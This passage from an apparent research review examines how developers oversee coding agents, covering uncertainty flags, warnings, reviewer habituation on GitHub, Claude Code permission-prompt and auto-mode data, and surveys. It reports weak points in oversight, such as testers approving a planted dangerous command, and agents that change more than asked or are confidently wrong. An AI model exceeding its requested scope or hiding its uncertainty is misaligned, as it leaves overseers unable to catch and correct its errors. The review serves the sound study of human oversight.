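A coding agent can also flag a choice in words. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, reports that the agents rarely signal uncertainty. *Waypoint* tests a system that requires an agent to signal any uncertainty in its plan, before it changes any code.

The agent lists the assumptions behind its plan and records whether it found evidence for each one in the project's code, took it from an outside source, plans to test it later, or is only asserting it. It also marks decisions that depart from the request, the existing code or common practice, and records the options it rejected. Before showing the plan to the developer, it rereads the draft for assumptions it relied on but didn't list.

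The designers chose not to ask the developer to confirm every assumption. One practitioner they interviewed habitually answered an agent's repeated requests with "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". In Waypoint, an assumption therefore counts as accepted unless the developer rejects it. This reduces routine clicking, but the record doesn't show whether the developer considered an accepted assumption or never read it.

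Sixteen developers each planned two new features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager. They planned one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review and revise the plan, in minutes | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| Separate requests, questions and comments | 54 | 83 |
| About tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
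| About what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |

Developers with Waypoint asked more about what the software should do and how the agent would verify it. They seem to have checked more closely, although the time includes waiting for the agent to revise the plan. They also found it easier to comment on particular parts of the plan, which may partly explain why they commented more.

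With Waypoint, participants were also more willing to let the agent go ahead without further changes. Of the 16 participants, 15 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz about the project and the plan did not differ significantly between the two systems. Their greater willingness may have been justified, since they had corrected more of the plan, or the tidy list of assumptions may have made the plan seem more thoroughly examined than it was. Three quiz questions per plan are too few to show which explanation is right.

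The experiment didn't measure unflagged errors. The researchers planted no false assumptions, and the participants never saw the finished code. Agents later carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests for its feature. The 16 versions that agents wrote without any plan also passed, so the tests could not show whether the review had prevented mistakes. The tests also missed at least one serious gap, in a program from the ordinary plan mode where the agent had left out the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

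A small change would make the design informative. The agent could build a false assumption into its plan but leave it off the list, and the researchers could compare how often people challenge that assumption with and without the list. In the password example, the list might mention the link's lifetime while another part of the plan depends on the link still working after its first use.

### Warnings and explanations

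Warning programmers that something is wrong is stronger than expressing doubt. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, a manipulated assistant resembling ChatGPT suggested MD5, an outdated method that is unsafe for passwords. The researchers tested reminders about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and published security guidelines.

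All three improved participants' awareness of security. But 32% of those notified that the AI's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak method, mistakenly and often confidently believing it was secure.

This matters for calculations about flags, which usually assume that people catch most flagged errors. In the first hypothetical example, programmers caught 80% of flagged errors, and flags had to mark at least 29% of all errors to increase the total caught. If people catch only 68% of flagged errors, that threshold rises to about 34%. The 34% figure is only an illustration, because the experiment concerned one well-known weakness, and even more people might miss an error that is harder to understand.

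Explaining the warnings might help. Bappy and colleagues cite earlier research on static analysis tools, which search code for likely faults without running it. Developers often misread these tools' warnings or lacked the context to judge how serious they were. But explanations can't help with faults that no warning mentions. The warning in the freelancers' experiment was about the planted weakness, so the experiment didn't measure unflagged errors.

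A general instruction can improve security without pointing to any particular line of code. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) studied password storage with 21 students and 80 freelancers, and told some participants to store passwords securely. This instruction significantly improved security among the freelancers, and it worked just as well when the researchers also told them to use an AI assistant.

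Participants received the instruction before they had any code to review, so it could influence what they asked the assistant to write. That may be why it helped, while the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's cockpit experiment did not. But the instruction named the exact property that the researchers later scored, so the experiment can't show whether it made people more or less careful about other matters. For example, someone told to store passwords securely might still overlook a reusable reset link.

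*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) examined explanations instead of warnings. Its 34 participants decided whether to accept each of nine real changes to an open-source project. An AI recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Depending on the condition, participants saw only the recommendation, the recommendation with written comments, or the recommendation and comments plus highlights and detailed explanations in the code.

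These highlights marked the parts of the code that mattered most to the AI's recommendation, not the parts it was uncertain about. Participants received no information about the AI's uncertainty in any condition.

| What participants saw | Trust, out of 5 | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Recommendation, comments and explanations in the code | 3.99 | 77.5% |

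People reported the most trust when they saw the fullest explanations, but agreed with the AI most often when they saw only the comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations gave people more to object to. All the written answers that disagreed with the AI's reasoning, or expressed uncertainty about it, came from the condition with the fullest explanations. But neither difference between the two conditions with comments was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. An error in their randomization also paired some code changes with some conditions more often than others.

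The AI's recommendation always matched what the project had done with the change, so by this standard every disagreement was a mistake and nobody could rely on the AI too much. The experiment therefore didn't measure over-reliance or missed errors, whether flagged or unflagged. The researchers propose adding flawed recommendations in future work. To test flags, they would also have to vary whether the AI expressed doubt about them.

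### Uncertainty in chatbot answers

Experiments on chatbots have tested both highlighted and written uncertainty. In 2023, Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues had people compare consumer products using an AI search tool, and found that they relied too much on the tool when its information was wrong. In a second experiment, participants who saw colored highlights based on the model's confidence spotted incorrect information more often and made more accurate decisions than those who didn't.

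This result is more encouraging than the one from highlighting code by token probability. One likely reason is that a highlighted fact about a product is easy to interpret and look up, whereas a highlighted word in a program may be doubtful for many reasons. But the improvement was in mistakes that the highlights helped people find. It doesn't show whether people caught wrong information that the model was confident about.

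Expressing uncertainty in words can also make people more careful. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Anaya González and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that expressing uncertainty in words reduces over-reliance.

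These overall results don't separate hedged wrong answers from unhedged ones, so they can't show whether trust shifted. They also don't show how people would treat a long piece of work with a few hedged parts, which is what a programmer receives from a coding agent. A programmer who doubts one choice in that work has to decide whether to doubt the rest, a decision that doesn't arise with a single short medical answer.

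Another approach is to show people that the model gives different answers to the same question. According to Bappy and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found that people relied on a chatbot less and understood more when they saw several answers that could contradict each other. Like telling people when automation is less reliable, this approach doesn't mark particular items as doubtful.

However, showing several answers can mislead programmers when the answers agree. Five of the 18 participants in the HiLDe experiment saw the same pattern repeated in the plain assistant's alternative versions of the code and wrongly took this as a sign that it was correct. One thought the pattern was "standard procedure".

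## Field records and surveys of programmers at work

Records of real work cover much longer periods than experiments do. GitHub keeps the code reviews of its public projects, and the makers of coding agents log what their users approve and reject. None of the published records compares programmers who see flags with programmers who don't, but they give some idea of how much checking programmers already do, and so how much flags could change it.

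### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of pull requests that coding agents submitted to public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. They selected the 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. They put each person's reviews in chronological order, and the table compares the first tenth with the last tenth.

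| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

These figures pool everyone's reviews, so the most active reviewers count most. Yu and colleagues therefore also split each person's reviews into an early half and a late half. The average person's approval rate rose modestly, from 30.5% to 36.6%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

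To test whether reviewers had become more lenient about all code, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than human-written ones (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, they approved agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often than human-written ones, partly because approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%. General leniency would have raised both rates. But the reviewers active in January and June were not all the same people, and only 26 people had reviewed enough agents' changes in both periods for the researchers to follow them individually.

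### Habituation or better code

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern better than justified trust does. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before. This doesn't follow, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and reading it less closely can be rational, as Moray argued about reliable machines in general. The four main agents in the data all received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The comparison with human-written changes can't separate the two explanations, because either one would raise approval only for agents' changes.

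The researchers have one piece of evidence against this explanation. Better agents should raise approval over time regardless of a reviewer's experience. When they estimated the effects of experience and date separately for 343 reviewers, approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with date for only 46%. However, half of the 400 reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, and each person's experience grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

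A reviewer's experience may also improve the code. Reviewers who also assign the agent's tasks gradually learn which tasks suit the agent and how to describe them. Approval would then rise with experience, and only for agents' changes, without anyone checking less. A better test of habituation would compare newcomers and experienced reviewers in the same month, on similar changes by the same agents.

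The evidence from comments is also weaker than it looks. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). But people usually write less when they approve a change than when they object to it, so some of this correlation would appear however carefully they read.

The approval rate is also the share of reviews, not of changes, that are approvals. A reviewer who comments twice on a change and then approves it has an approval rate of 33%, while one who comments once and then approves has a rate of 50%. The rise from 27.9% to 42.4%, or from one approval in every 3.6 reviews to one in every 2.4, would also occur if the agents' changes needed fewer rounds of correction.

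The median time from submitting a change to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes waited longer in a queue and that reviewers then spent less time reading them. The longer wait is plausible, but this measure doesn't separate waiting from reading, so it isn't evidence that reading time fell.

### The follow-up study

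In September, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) returned to the same reviews in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* and examined the text of 10,104 inline comments. Because the data were the same, they necessarily found the rise in approvals again, which they describe as small. They found no decline in the comments themselves, which averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. Comments also referred to specific code, asked questions and proposed actions about as often as before.

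The earlier fall in words per review must therefore come mostly from fewer comments, not shorter ones. This counts somewhat against habituation, since a reviewer who had begun to skim would probably write vaguer comments. But it doesn't rule it out, because a reviewer could read half the files as carefully as before and ignore the rest.

The follow-up also describes no clear trend in the approval rate for human-written changes, where the first paper had described a decline. Reviewers still don't seem to have become more lenient in general, but there is now less reason to think they were growing stricter with people while becoming more lenient with agents.

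A computer analysis did show that each reviewer's later comments differed from the earlier ones more than a random division of the same comments would. But reviewers changed in different directions, and moving to another part of the project could cause the same change. When Yu and colleagues trained a program to recognize comments from the later half, it scored 0.74 on a common measure of accuracy, compared with 0.71 for labeling every group of comments "late". A team could hardly use such a program to spot careless reviewers. The researchers say the clearest test would be the rate of defects that appear after a change enters the project, which their data don't include.

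### Approvals, interruptions and questions in Claude Code

In Anthropic's usage records from early 2026, more experienced users also approved more. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that users shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

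This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of vigilance. By the company's breakdown, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. Someone who approves every action also has less need to interrupt, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. The comparison is also between groups with different levels of experience, and the experienced group excludes people who tried the agent and gave up.

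Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So people may intervene less because there is less to correct.

The agent's questions are the closest thing to flags in these records. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic doesn't report what users answered, how often an answer changed what the agent would have done, or whether people checked the remaining work less after answering. A drop in checking would be direct evidence that trust had shifted. A company could measure this by withholding a random share of the agent's questions, letting the agent make those choices itself, and comparing how people reviewed the remaining work with and without the questions. Comparing sessions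 with many questions to sessions with few wouldn't isolate the effect, because sessions with many questions involve harder tasks.

### What happens when prompts pile up

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. Anthropic published the figures to explain why an automatic check would replace most prompts, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly prompts work.

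The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless. If 3% of commands should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, but so does someone who refuses 3% at random. Plans also contain more choices that a user might want to change, so people would probably reject more plans than commands even if they read both carefully.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in an artificial project. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no work of their own at risk, so people on real projects may refuse more often. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and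 less careful from the start.

A prompt before nearly every action is a flag with a very high false-alarm rate, much like Skitka's "Verify" label. The automatic check is more selective, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. From Anthropic's published counts, we can calculate how the testers did on the commands it would have let through.

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
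|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. They made these decisions without the check's help, so the second figure estimates the share of unflagged errors that people would stop catching if they relied completely on an automatic system. If the check had flagged dangerous commands instead of blocking them, and the testers had refused every flagged command and approved the rest without looking, they would have stopped 937 dangerous commands instead of 143. They would have missed six that they had caught before.

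A shift in trust would therefore do very little harm in this setting. It could do more harm in code review, where people already resolve more defects without flags. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 39% of silent defects with no flags.

Users see fewer approval requests under the new default. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users may well read the requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, but they may also assume that everything else is safe. Anthropic hasn't published figures on either effect.

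### When programmers want to be interrupted

Surveys can record preferences that don't appear in logs. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of the 203 agent users wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Pausing on ambiguous instructions requires the agent to detect its own uncertainty. A rule can make the agent check before it changes critical code, such as payment code, however confident it is, so this kind of pause is more useful against confident mistakes.

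Respondents' most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Fewer (34%) had stepped in because of a risky command. People who had corrected misunderstandings were more likely than the others to want a pause for ambiguous instructions (66% compared with 40%). Respondents seem to want interruptions for the kinds of mistake they have seen. This is sensible, but it gives them no reason to ask for interruptions about kinds of mistake they have never noticed.

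Although 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were slightly more likely to say this, with a correlation of 0.22. Frequent requests may tire people into approving code they don't understand, or people who don't understand the code may find requests harder to answer.

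The 21 engineers in the *Hedwig* survey mostly wanted to hear from the agent at milestones, and 12 of them worried about losing their understanding of the code. The researchers then built a system that learns from each approval and refusal when to ask again. For example, after five approvals of changes to one file, it is less likely to ask about that file.

This could reduce pointless interruptions, but it treats every approval as a considered judgment. In the researchers' test, a simulated developer who approved at least 90% of requests counted as preferring fewer check-ins. Someone who approved requests at Claude Code's average rate of 97% would qualify, even if they had stopped reading the prompts. The agent would then ask less because the user had become careless. The test used invented approval histories, so it can't show how often this would happen with real developers.

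### Which signals programmers trust

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes interviews with 17 experienced developers in summer 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Afterwards, many relied on something easier to check than the code. They approved the plan and assumed the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed a summary of the changes.

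The developers trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed, although two agents can easily share a wrong assumption.

The developers put little weight on the agent's confidence. One said that when the agent explained why it had done something, it was wrong about 10% of the time but "very confident, so you don't get to know". Such a user can currently infer little from an agent not mentioning any doubts, but might infer more if the agent's flags proved useful.

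The ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* reported similar shortcuts. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed quickly through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line. Another barely read the finished code, having already seen its core in the plan. Either habit can work alone, but on a team, one person may skim the plan and another the code, each relying on the other's review.

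People who review a project's changes describe themselves as much stricter. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
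| Would approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

For AI-written changes, 57.5% of respondents said the expertise of the person who prompted the AI affected their trust, and 32.3% said the reputation of the AI tool did. They also paid more attention to the size of the change. These results may differ from the Microsoft interviews partly because those developers were mostly checking work they had requested and planned themselves, whereas a project reviewer often first sees a change when someone submits it.

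The survey question about uncertainty is the most relevant to flags. It described part of a change that was probably not wrong but that the reviewer couldn't verify in time, and the answers suggest that many reviewers would take a flag seriously. But in that scenario the reviewer had already noticed the uncertainty, and Rahman and colleagues didn't ask how it would affect checking of the rest of the change. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." A written flag is also LLM-generated evidence, so this respondent might ignore an agent's flags as well as its reassurances.

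### Stated caution and recorded behavior

The gap in stated trust between human-written and AI-written changes was only slightly smaller among respondents who had reviewed more AI-written ones (a correlation of −0.13). In the GitHub records, however, the approval rate for agents' changes rose with experience and passed the rate for human-written changes by mid-2025. These findings could both be true, because they cover different people at different times and agents may get easier tasks. A reviewer can also distrust AI in general and still approve a particular change.

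Most reviewers (61.1%) said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. But the reviewers named no more ways of checking difficult logic in AI-written changes (2.90 on average, compared with 3.03 for human-written ones). They did report a different mix of methods for AI-written changes, with more testing and less reliance on explanations.

Caution about code also doesn't necessarily extend to an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the people who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without a close look. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. People who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve actions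 this way (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

These are still self-reports, and quickly approving a familiar command may be reasonable. Developers who inspected line-by-line displays of code changes were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without looking closely. The researchers suggest that the displays give people something concrete to check, though careful people may simply do both kinds of checking.

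Experiments that control what people know about who or what wrote the code are a better test of whether stated distrust affects decisions. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions labeled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on what the developers accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In a smaller experiment by Tang and colleagues, 28 students had to check and repair code. When they knew that an AI had written it, they did some kinds of checking more and performed better on some measures. Knowing where code came from may therefore help people who are already working through it but do little for those who only have to accept or reject it.
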